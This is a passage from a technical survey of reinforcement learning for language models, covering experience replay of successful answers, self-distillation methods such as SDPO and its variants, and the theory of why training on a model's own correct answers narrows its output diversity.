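A loss on fresh successes can use only the correct answers in the current batch. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers includes no correct answer in 85% of cases, and VAPO's loss then has nothing to reinforce on that problem. A replay buffer can store a rare success and reuse it in later batches that have none.

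The amount of sampling this saves depends on how often the program reuses each success, which averaged about 26 times in the Atari experiments. SPEAR empties its buffer after every replay, so each stored attempt contributes to only one extra update. Qin and colleagues estimate that the replay adds 10% to 25% to the computation. On ALFWorld and WebShop, the time per training step hardly changed because generating new attempts takes most of it. In maths, the time per step rose by about 5% for Qwen2.5 and 26% for Qwen3, partly because the trained models wrote longer answers and called tools more often.

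#### Staleness

A likelihood loss on successful answers pulls the model toward a filtered version of the policy that generated them, which is an older policy when the answers are replayed. Suppose that 90% of a model's early successes used reasoning in plain text and 10% used code, and that the model now uses each half the time, with equal success. Its fresh successes are split evenly, so the average push from a loss on them is zero. A loss on the early successes gives the logit for plain text an average upward push of $0.9-0.5=0.4$, which moves the model back toward the earlier split. This is consistent with the SPEAR experiments, where the model failed to switch to code under plain replay.

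PPO's clip makes this pull weaker but also more one-sided. In a simplified case, the choice between text and code is a single token, and every stored success has an advantage of 1. The probability of code has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, a ratio of 5, so the clip removes the gradient from all the stored successes that used code. The probability of text has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, a ratio of 0.56, so the successes that used text keep 56% of their gradient. The total push toward text is 0.25, down from 0.4, and no gradient from the stored successes opposes it. The clip therefore can't prevent the stored successes from pulling the model back toward outdated habits. Keeping only successes from the last two or three training steps can, because a policy doesn't usually change that much in so few steps.

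The ratio also weakens the gradient from rare successes that the current model has become unlikely to repeat, because the ratio for them is small. Oh and colleagues suspected the same effect when their replay failed in ACER. SPEAR learns less from such successes in exchange for stability.

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, also identify staleness as the main obstacle. They argue that plain replay can destabilise training because a language model's policy drifts quickly with each gradient step. Their method removes answers from the buffer once they pass a certain age and adds replayed answers to a full batch of fresh ones instead of replacing any. On five maths benchmarks with three sizes of Qwen3 base model, it outperformed both GRPO and plain replay. It was also the only method tested that beat GRPO at every size on a measure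 combining accuracy with the number of tokens used.

Yoo and colleagues replay answers with large advantages of either sign. In a group of eight, a lone wrong answer has a GRPO advantage of −2.65 and a lone correct one has +2.65, and both have the same priority for replay. Their results are therefore evidence about replay in general, and weaker evidence about a loss on successes alone. *ExGRPO* (2025) is closer to that case because it adds only past successful answers to GRPO. It also examines how the characteristics of those answers affect performance.

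#### Flawed successes

A flawed success is an answer that earned full reward for a bad reason, such as an invalid derivation that happened to end in the right number. The update rules of VAPO, SRFT and SPEAR show how long such an answer would keep influencing training, though the experiments on these methods didn't test this by planting flawed successes.

When the loss uses only fresh successes, a flawed answer directly affects only the updates on its own batch. Those updates make the model more likely to write something similar, but the answer has no further influence unless the model does so. With a replay buffer, training on the stored answer can keep raising its probability even if the model never samples it again. SPEAR replays the answer once before emptying the buffer, while a buffer like the one for Atari could replay it dozens of times.

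The filters in these methods don't remove flawed answers that receive full reward, because they all use the reward. Such an answer passes SPEAR's median test just as a sound one does. In self-imitation learning, it loses influence only once the value model has learned to predict the undeserved reward.

Rules that favour surprising successes can raise the share of wrong answers among those the model learns from. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers. If the model correctly solves a problem 80% of the time, about one in 400 of its accepted answers is wrong, but if it solves the problem only 1% of the time, about half are. The return exceeds the value estimate most on such hard problems, so self-imitation learning would sample their accepted answers most often and give them the most weight.

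Qin and colleagues list a related limitation of SPEAR. When tools are unreliable, an agent may succeed or fail by luck, so a reward for the final outcome can't distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. They suggest scoring each step of an attempt, for example by having another language model judge whether the reasoning is consistent, but leave this to future work.

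## Distillation from the model acting as its own teacher

A likelihood loss on a successful answer reinforces every token in it, including any false starts. Self-distillation is meant to evaluate each token separately, by comparing the model's predictions with and without extra information. The model with the extra information is the teacher, and training moves the predictions of the model without it, the student, toward the teacher's. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) built self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Because SDPO replaces GRPO's advantages, most results on it test self-distillation as the whole objective, and only a few experiments add self-distillation to a reward objective.

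### The teacher's prompt

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a chemistry question and two are right. For each wrong answer, SDPO builds a second prompt containing the question, one of the right answers labelled as a correct solution, and an instruction to solve the question correctly. In programming tasks, the prompt can also include the error message from the model's program.

To get the teacher's predictions, the training program places the student's answer after the second prompt and records the probability that the model gives to every possible next token at each position. This takes one extra pass through the model, which is much faster than having the teacher generate a new answer.

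### From token probabilities to a loss

The loss compares the two sets of predictions at every position $t$ of the student's answer:

$$L_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the extra information and $\pi_T$ is the teacher, which the optimiser treats as a constant. Hübotter and colleagues show that the gradient is a policy gradient in which every possible next token $v$ has its own advantage:

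$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_T(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The following made-up numbers are for one position in a wrong answer, where the student chose "add" and should have chosen "subtract".

| Next token | Student | Teacher | SDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| subtract | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| multiply | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

GRPO would give "add" the same negative advantage as every other token in the answer, including the correct steps. A likelihood loss on the correct answer wouldn't train on this position, because the position is in a different answer. The target of a likelihood loss is also a single token with probability 1, whereas SDPO's target is the whole teacher column. In practice, SDPO compares the 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

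If the extra information were only that the answer will be correct, an ideal teacher would be the filtered policy, which favours tokens that raise the chance of success. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and self-distillation have the same update direction when the teacher is optimal. But SDPO's teacher has a particular solution in its prompt, so it may also favour that solution's method, wording and layout.

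The dense target seems to help. When Hübotter and colleagues instead used an ordinary likelihood loss on correct answers written by the initial teacher, the model scored 42.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 48.8% for SDPO. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used solutions that the model's own answers agreed on, without a verifier. Distillation gained 10.5 points, while a likelihood loss on the same solutions gained 1.4.

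### Where SDPO works well

Hübotter and colleagues trained two models on each of five tasks: chemistry, physics, biology, materials science and tool use. In seven of the ten cases, SDPO's best score within five hours was higher than GRPO's. The largest gain was on chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 57.5% at best. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average.

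The method depends on a model's ability to use the information in its prompt. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and it did worse than GRPO with the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B. But SDPO can fail even with a larger model. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that its maths score fell to zero within 20 steps when training started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning. The paper attributes SDPO's instability in maths to the suppression of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often come before a model checks its work.

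SDPO is also better at specialising than at preserving other skills. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on maths. SDPO with a frozen teacher raised the model's score on AIME competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. On logic puzzles, SDPO lowered the score from 81.6% to 74.5%, and GRPO only to 80.8%.

Distilling the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its final response helped on tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format. In maths it lowered the AIME score from 56.4% to 38.1%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that long solutions contain many tokens that barely affect correctness, such as redundant checks and formatting habits, and that the loss reinforces them.

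### How the student changes its teacher

Because the teacher is the same model with a longer prompt, training the student also changes the teacher:

1. The student writes answers.
2. The teacher, built from the student's weights, rescores them.
3. The student moves toward the teacher's predictions.
4. The updated weights go into the next teacher.

If the student and teacher make the same mistake with the same probability, the advantage is zero and the loss does not correct it. If the teacher slightly favours a needless phrase, the student learns to use it more, and the next teacher may favour it more strongly.

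The verifier doesn't directly prevent this, since it only determines which solutions go into the teacher's prompt. A model that ignored the extra information and always wrote the same token would make identical predictions in both roles, so its SDPO loss would be zero. Something similar happened in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* when the teacher always used the student's current weights. Entropy and the training loss both reached zero within a few steps, and training collapsed.

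Slowing the teacher's changes helps. An exponential moving average (EMA) moves the teacher's weights a small fraction of the way toward the student's at each step. At 1% per step, the teacher takes 69 steps to lose half of its original weights' influence, and at 5% it takes 14. Hübotter and colleagues compared several teachers on LiveCodeBench:

| Teacher | Best accuracy in the first 90 steps |
|---|---|
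| Student's current weights | 36.1 |
| Frozen initial model | 48.8 |
| EMA at 1% per step | 49.3 |
| Current teacher mixed with the initial one | 50.6 |

Training eventually diverged when the teacher used the student's current weights. The frozen teacher came within two points of the best result, so most of SDPO's benefit in this test didn't require the teacher to improve.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues separated the effects of how much and how often the teacher changes. With a 5% EMA, their maths-trained model averaged 65.3% over five benchmarks. Moving the teacher 40% of the way toward the student every ten steps and freezing it in between, for about the same total change, raised the average to 71.8%. Copying the student completely every ten steps raised it to 72.9%. A teacher can evidently stay close to the student without causing collapse if its predictions stay fixed for a while.

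The teacher's prompt also affects how varied the trained model's outputs are. When Hübotter and colleagues added the student's original attempt to the prompt, the trained model's average entropy was 0.23 instead of 0.38, and its accuracy was 44.5% instead of 48.3%. The attempt biased the teacher toward what the student had already written.

### A formatting habit that took over

The clearest case of the loop amplifying an artefact comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on maths, then science, tool use and programming. The model averaged 61.60 over ten benchmarks before training, and the table gives its average after each stage.

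| Last task trained | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, 5% EMA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 64.47 | 64.26 | 60.64 |
| Science | 66.89 | 66.97 | 55.31 |
| Tool use | 69.12 | 59.00 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 69.90 | 52.55 | 0.02 |

The collapsed model endlessly repeated "boxed", a typesetting command that the maths and science prompts require around the final answer, while the tool-use prompts require a different format. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loop in which the student generates the command, the teacher gives it a high probability, and the next update makes it more common. The divergence between teacher and student fell sharply during this stage, so their predictions closely matched even though the answers were useless.

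Leaving a random 75% of tokens out of the loss reduced the damage, raising the average after the tool-use stage to 23.51. Training on programming instead of tool use as the third task also helped. The model kept much of its ability in maths and science, but its score on the tool-use test still fell below 1%.

The loop can't be the only cause of such failures. With another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning on the first three tasks also brought the average to zero, and SDPO with a frozen teacher brought it to 11.63, while GRPO reached 71.84. SDPO also doesn't always cause more forgetting than GRPO. After training on programming alone, Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO model averaged 42.4 on other benchmarks, slightly above the GRPO model's 41.8.

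### Collapse from training on correct answers

SDPO can also collapse on a single task. In *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions, with eight answers per question. The teacher's prompt for each answer contained a different correct answer from the same group. Accuracy started at 41.1%, and the table shows the best accuracy reached within each time limit.

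| Training | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.1 | 75.9 | 78.9 |
| SDPO | 71.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| SRPO (the proposed remedy) | 69.2 | 81.8 | 83.0 |

The table doesn't show the collapse because it reports the best score so far, which can't fall. In the training curves, SDPO rose faster than GRPO, then fell behind it and collapsed. Its peak was still higher than GRPO's, so stopping early would have avoided the problem on this task. Averaged over all five tasks, SDPO led 64.8 to 61.8 after one hour but trailed 71.1 to 74.0 after ten hours.

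Li and colleagues then trained on failed and correct answers separately. Training on only the failed answers kept most of SDPO's benefit, while training on only the correct ones lowered performance and hastened the collapse. They argue that a failed answer contains errors for the teacher to correct, but a correct answer usually doesn't, so making it more like another correct answer imposes an arbitrary preference between equally good solutions. They also found that the teacher's entropy rose during training, which made its predictions a less certain target.

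Their remedy, Sample-Routed Policy Optimization (SRPO), applies the SDPO loss only to failed answers whose group contains a correct one. All other answers get the GRPO loss. SRPO also multiplies the SDPO loss on each token by a weight proportional to $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the teacher's entropy, so a token with a teacher entropy of 0.1 nats counts about four times as much as one with 1.5. Over the five tasks, SRPO averaged 77.4% after ten hours, 3.4 points above GRPO. Without the entropy weights it averaged 75.6%, so choosing the loss by correctness accounts for about half of that lead.

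SDPO's settings may have contributed to its collapse. Its learning rate was ten times GRPO's and twice SRPO's, and its teacher's EMA rate was 5%, which performed worst in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' maths runs. Hübotter and colleagues had chosen SDPO's settings for accuracy within five hours, so they may not suit longer training. The choice of settings affects the comparison between methods more than the comparison between failed and correct answers.

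### Targets averaged over several solutions

Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, give a more general reason why a model's own verified answers can make poor teachers. Suppose a question has several verified solutions, and solution $j$ goes into the teacher's prompt with probability $\mu_j$. The student can't know which solution the teacher has, so the best it can do is match an average of the teachers' predictions $p_j$:

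$$q^\star=\sum_j\mu_j\,p_j\qquad\text{or}\qquad q^\star\propto\prod_j p_j^{\mu_j}$$

The sum applies to the KL divergence from teacher to student, and the product to the divergence from student to teacher.

Such an average needn't match any workable solution. For example, suppose one verified solution factors an equation, another uses the quadratic formula, and the student has begun factoring. At each step, the teacher given the factoring solution assigns a probability of 0.02 to switching methods, and the other teacher assigns 0.30. With equal weights, the target is 0.16, so a student that matched it would have only a 17% chance of getting through ten steps without switching. A proper mixture of the two solutions would give the formula less weight once the student had begun factoring, but $\mu_j$ stays fixed.

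Averaging can also favour whichever method is already more common. Suppose a model always answers correctly, factors 60% of the time, and as a teacher multiplies the odds of a method by nine when its prompt contains an example of that method. The teacher then gives factoring a probability of 0.93 or 0.14, depending on the example. Since 60% of the examples use factoring, the target is 0.62 under the sum and 0.70 under the product. Both exceed 0.60, so factoring becomes more common and appears in more prompts. A likelihood loss on fresh correct answers would not, on average, push the model toward either method. This simplified calculation doesn't establish what happened in the chemistry runs.

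In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem using teachers whose prompts contained reference solutions from a larger model. They prove that the student can't remove part of the distillation loss because it doesn't have the reference. That part equals the information that the reference gives about the next token. They argue that further training pushes the model to memorise links between questions and references. In their experiment, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while the model increasingly cited a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt.

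### Adding self-distillation to GRPO

These experiments come closest to testing an auxiliary loss, because they combine self-distillation with GRPO:

| Benchmarks | GRPO alone | With self-distillation added |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6, five versions (Shan and colleagues) | 39.59 | 34.35 to 39.11 |
| Five image-and-text benchmarks (Yang and colleagues) | 53.86 | 52.91 |
| Four sciences and tool use, 10 hours (Li and colleagues) | 74.0 | 72.3 |

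Shan and colleagues added a distillation loss with a weight of at most 0.1 and varied the direction of the KL divergence. All five versions lowered pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, from 43.51% to between 36.64% and 41.98%. Li and colleagues instead mixed the self-distillation advantages with GRPO's, giving GRPO's 90% of the weight. Their mixture scored 67.2 after one hour, compared with 61.8 for GRPO, but was behind GRPO after five hours.

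Averaging over solutions isn't enough on its own to make SDPO fail. In a matched run by Shan and colleagues, SDPO alone scored 41.51% on LiveCodeBench, almost two percentage points above GRPO, even though its teacher also relied on the model's own verified answers. Hübotter and colleagues found that mixing GRPO's advantage estimates into SDPO made it much better on a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly worse on stronger models.

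### Using the teacher only to set the size of an update

Reinforcement learning with self-distillation (RLSD), the method that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves the verifier to decide whether a token's probability rises or falls. The teacher sets only the size of the change. For a token $y_t$ in an answer with GRPO advantage $A$, the new advantage is

$$\hat A_t=A\,\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big],\qquad w_t=\left(\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)}$$

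If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.55 and the student gives it 0.50, $w_t$ is 1.10 in a correct answer and 0.91 in a wrong one. The factor in brackets is always positive, so the teacher can't turn a penalty into a reward or reverse the reinforcement of a flawed answer that the verifier accepts.

RLSD averaged 56.18% on the five image-and-text benchmarks, 2.32 points more than GRPO, and kept entropy higher. The gain is large given how little the teacher changes training. In the published settings, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, so the teacher never alters an advantage by more than 10% and has no influence after step 50. The results table gives no error ranges, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to chance.

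SC-GRPO (self-conditioned GRPO), from Shan and colleagues, uses the teacher in a similar way. It puts one of the model's own verified answers in the teacher's prompt and measures the KL divergence $D$ between teacher and student at each token. It then multiplies the token's GRPO gradient by $D/(D+c)$, where $c$ is normally the 75th percentile of $D$ in the batch. Tokens where the verified answer barely changes the model's predictions get a weight near zero, and a token at the 75th percentile gets 0.5. When every answer in a group fails, SC-GRPO instead puts a randomly chosen failed answer in the teacher's prompt and gives a small bonus to answers that differ from it.

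With Qwen3-8B, SC-GRPO averaged 47.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 39.4% for GRPO. Its pass@8 was 64.1%, compared with 53.3%. SC-GRPO does not apply its token weights to groups with exactly one correct answer or no wrong answers. Shan and colleagues also tested a version that ignores groups in which every answer fails. When they extended that version's weights to groups with one correct answer, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 41.4% to 38.6% and entropy collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the single correct answer dominating the teacher's signal.

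## Why reinforcing its own successes can narrow a model's output

A loss on correct answers can reduce variety, as a prompt with three possible answers shows. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.30, correct answer B with probability 0.10 and wrong answer C with probability 0.60. The filtered policy, which keeps only the correct answers, gives A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, so a model that fit it perfectly would keep the odds of A to B at 3 to 1.

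Gradient descent moves toward the target gradually. With a likelihood loss, each step changes an answer's logit by its target probability minus its current probability, scaled by the learning rate. The table shows the effect of one step with a learning rate of 1.

| Answer | Start | Filtered policy | Push on logit | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.45 | 0.51 |
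| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.13 |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.36 |

The odds of A to B are now 4.05 to 1, up from 3 to 1. A appears three times as often as B among the correct answers, so its logit increased three times as much. The odds would have stayed the same only if both logits had increased equally.

If the trainer kept the original target, later steps would undo the overshoot, and the policy would settle at 0.75 and 0.25. A trainer that samples again gets a new target from the new model, with A at 0.80 and B at 0.20. The second step then raises the odds to 5.0 to 1, so repeated sampling makes the temporary overshoot permanent.

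Smaller steps don't remove the drift. With very small steps and exact averages over all possible samples, the odds depend on accuracy as follows:

| Accuracy | Odds of A to B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 8 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 24 to 1 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% | 74 to 1 | 0.01 |

The plain policy gradient gives the same table because its average update on a single prompt has the same direction. In this idealised case, adding a likelihood term therefore speeds up the narrowing but doesn't change the odds at a given accuracy.

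The two losses differ when samples are limited. A group of eight samples contains no B 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). Suppose it contains three As and five Cs. GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the group, so B's logit does not change. The likelihood loss treats A as the only correct answer and lowers B's logit by 0.10, which reduces B's probability from 0.10 to 0.088 in one step. On average, the increases from groups that contain B outweigh these decreases, but such groups become less common as B becomes rarer. At a probability of 0.01, B is missing from 92% of groups.

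The narrowing therefore comes from gradient steps, finite sampling and repetition, not from selecting correct answers alone. Its size is harder to predict in a real language model because answers share weights. A step that raises the probability of A can also raise that of B if the two share most of their reasoning.

### Expected reward and inverse probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the drift to the expected-reward objective. Their theorem covers a policy with a separate logit for each outcome and very small, exact gradient steps. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage (its reward minus the average reward), then

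$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

This is the self-reinforcing update that *CGL* derives for GRPO's tokens, applied to whole outcomes. When two outcomes are equally good, the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, and that exploration bonuses, entropy bonuses and KL penalties only lessen or delay it.

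The formula supports a weaker conclusion, because advantages shrink as the model fails less often. If every answer the model can give is correct, all advantages are zero and the odds stop changing. In the three-answer example, the odds grow without limit, but more and more slowly. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty also adds its own term to the equation, which can offset the drift.

The result also depends on the update rule. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses an update that divides each sample's push by the probability of the sampled token. If each answer is a single token, A and B then get the same average push, and the ratio between them stays at 3 to 1. The optimisers that train large models don't exactly match either rule.

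Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, divides an outcome's reward by its probability. The push on its logit becomes

$$r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

In the three-answer example, the pushes are +0.4 for A, +0.8 for B and −1.2 for C, so one step lowers the odds of A to B from 3:1 to about 2:1. The pushes vanish when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means 0.5 each for A and B. Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability by its share of the sampled group, with a minimum so that rare outcomes don't get enormous weights.

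They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark where a language model must find as many valid explanations of some data as it can. The table gives the percentage of valid explanations found, averaged over five runs. FlowRL also aims to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward. All three methods included a KL penalty.

| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
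| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. On causal graphs, IPS-GRPO found between 17.6% and 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and floor, and the table shows the best result. In a molecule design test, it found 1,580 distinct molecules above a high reward threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method given the same budget of 10,000 reward evaluations.

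IPS-GRPO needs a rule for when two answers count as the same outcome. If the outcome is the final number, every correct solution to 17 × 24 has the same outcome, 408, and the method doesn't stop the model from settling on a few ways to solve the problem. A grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows this limit. Two goals had equal reward, but 35 paths led to one and seven to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus almost always ended up at the goal with 35 paths. IPS-GRPO kept reaching both goals but still settled on a few paths to each.

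Inverse probability scaling also doesn't apply directly to PPO with a value model, because PPO's updates depend on value estimates and not on how often each outcome occurs. Neither the theorem nor the experiments include an added likelihood term.

### Loss of paths in planning tasks

A theorem in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers a case closer to a positive-example loss. The paper treats planning as finding a path through a network of nodes. A model receives a start and a target and writes the nodes in between. It earns a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, with no baseline subtracted. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy-gradient loss is identical to the supervised training loss on the valid paths the model has just sampled.

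They also prove that variety keeps falling after the model has stopped making mistakes. Their measure is the divergence from an even split $U$ over the $n$ valid next nodes to the policy $\pi$. In terms of the logits $z_k$ of those nodes, it equals

$$D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,\pi)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}-\frac1n\sum_k z_k-\log n$$

Once every sampled path is valid, the updates to the logits average to zero, and each update leaves the mean logit unchanged. But the first term curves upward, so random changes to the logits raise it on average. For example, if two valid nodes each have probability 0.5, sampling one of them and taking a step of size 1 raises its probability to 0.73 and lowers the other's to 0.27.

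GRPO has no gradient on groups whose responses are all correct, but a positive-example loss does, so the theory predicts that the added loss will cause narrowing here that GRPO alone wouldn't. It doesn't predict how fast the output will narrow. The effect of this noise grows with the square of the step size, and may be very small at the learning rates used for large models.

The theorem assumes that the model's next choice depends only on the current node and the target. Wang and colleagues checked this on small one-layer transformers trained on a random network of 100 nodes. They measured variety as the number of distinct valid paths in 100 attempts at the same pair of nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached and kept 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of paths fell until it produced only one per pair. Accuracy on new pairs also eventually declined. The experiment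 used a policy gradient without a baseline, which amounts to training on correct answers alone, and did not include a clipped objective.

Wang and colleagues found that Q-learning, which trains the model to predict future reward, preserved variety in the model's output but needed a reward for each step. With a reward only for the finished path, accuracy fell to almost zero.

### What a KL penalty preserves

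In the planning experiments, a KL penalty kept more paths alive at the cost of training accuracy. Researchers disagree about how far such penalties protect variety in general. The usual objective is the expected reward minus $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use this formula in a setting where one model learns to write subtle reasoning errors and another learns to catch them. They prove that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, so does $\pi^*$, and conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues take the opposite view in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented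 at the ICLR conference in 2026, arguing that common KL-regularised objectives have narrow optima.

Both claims are consistent with the formula, because a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. In the three-answer example, with the starting policy as the reference and $\beta=0.04$, wrong answer C keeps a probability of about one in 48 billion. A correct answer could become just as rare if its reward were slightly lower or the reference model seldom gave it. Even a correct answer with a probability of 0.0001 appears in only 1% of batches of 100 attempts, so it adds almost nothing to the variety a user sees.

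If A and B earn equal rewards, the optimal odds of A to B remain 3 to 1 for any $\beta$, because the penalty preserves the reference model's imbalance. But even a small difference in reward can change the odds greatly. If a formatting slip lowers B's reward by 0.1, the optimal odds become 37 to 1 at $\beta=0.04$ and about 66,000 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$.

These figures describe an objective that GRPO doesn't actually optimise. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine what happens when a trainer puts a KL estimate directly into the loss, as GRPO does. The estimate has the right average value but the wrong average gradient. On fresh samples, the gradient of GRPO's penalty on a token is

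$$-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

Averaging over tokens drawn from $\pi_\theta$ cancels the $\pi_\theta$ in the denominator and leaves $-\sum\pi_{\text{ref}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of a likelihood loss whose target is the reference model's next-token distribution. GRPO's KL penalty is therefore close to an auxiliary likelihood term, with a fixed target instead of the model's own successes.

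The difference changes the optimum considerably. The next table treats each answer as a single token and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Answer A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0.9 and C earns 0.

| Weight $\beta$ | Odds of A to B at the KL objective's optimum | Odds where GRPO's penalty settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 37 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 66,000 to 1 | 101 to 1 |

A proof about the optimum of the KL objective therefore gives little basis for predicting whether a GRPO run will keep or lose variety. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy and stability, not variety. In their on-policy runs on maths problems, they got better models by putting the simplest KL estimate in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, than by using the alternatives. Their analysis covers the policy gradient and its penalty, but not an added loss on the model's own correct answers.

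### Clipping, entropy and random rewards

Clipping can also change how varied a model's output is. Chen and colleagues isolated its effect by giving each answer a reward of 0 or 1 at random. Such rewards contain no information about correctness, so a change in entropy can't come from learning which answers are right. A common approximation, which relates entropy to the covariance between log-probability and advantage, predicts no change in this case, but it omits second-order effects and clipping.

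The second-order effect is easiest to see with two options. Suppose a random update moves the gap between their logits up or down by 1 with equal chance:

| Starting split | Entropy before | Entropy after either shift | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.69 | 0.58 or 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 95–5 | 0.20 | 0.09 or 0.38 | 0.24 |

Any shift from an even split between two options lowers entropy, but when the split is lopsided, a shift back toward even raises entropy by more than a shift further away lowers it. Chen and colleagues prove that, for small unclipped updates and two options, average entropy rises if one option has a probability above 0.824 and falls if both are below that. For more than two options, they derive a corresponding measure of how skewed the policy is.

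They then use a bound on the clipped update to argue that the upper clip lowers entropy. Consistent with this, in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with the clip and rose without it, although the clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

Higher entropy didn't reliably mean better or worse performance. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem maths test, often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 unclipped steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little after 20 passes through a harder set of training problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that concentrating the policy helps when most of its probability is already on correct answers but can reinforce mistakes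 otherwise.

Their theory covers only the policy gradient under random rewards, where about half of the pushes are downward. It doesn't show that an unclipped loss on correct answers would raise entropy, because that loss pushes in a consistent direction on prompts where the model sometimes fails. On a prompt that the model always gets right, however, the loss gives random pushes that average to zero, so the two-option calculation applies. Sampling noise then lowers average entropy while the two phrasings are fairly balanced and raises it once one phrasing's probability exceeds 82.4%.

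This result seems to conflict with the planning theorem, in which random pushes always reduce variety on average, because the two use different measures of variety. When an option's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, entropy hardly changes, but the divergence from an even split increases substantially. A model can therefore lose rare correct answers while its entropy stays steady.

### Strategy collapse

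Huang, Xu and Li (October 2026) proposed in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that narrowing can eventually destroy accuracy as well as variety. They observed abrupt drops in accuracy late in training with GRPO and four related recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. They explain these drops in terms of strategies. Two answers belong to the same strategy if a gradient step that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to steps on other answers. On correct MATH-500 solutions, these groups largely matched recognisable solution methods.

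The argument combines two theorems:

1. If accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, training concentrates almost all of the probability for a given prompt on one strategy, with high probability. The proof assumes long answers, a very small learning rate and fresh samples at each step.
2. Useful accuracy on a varied set of test questions requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and this number grows with accuracy.

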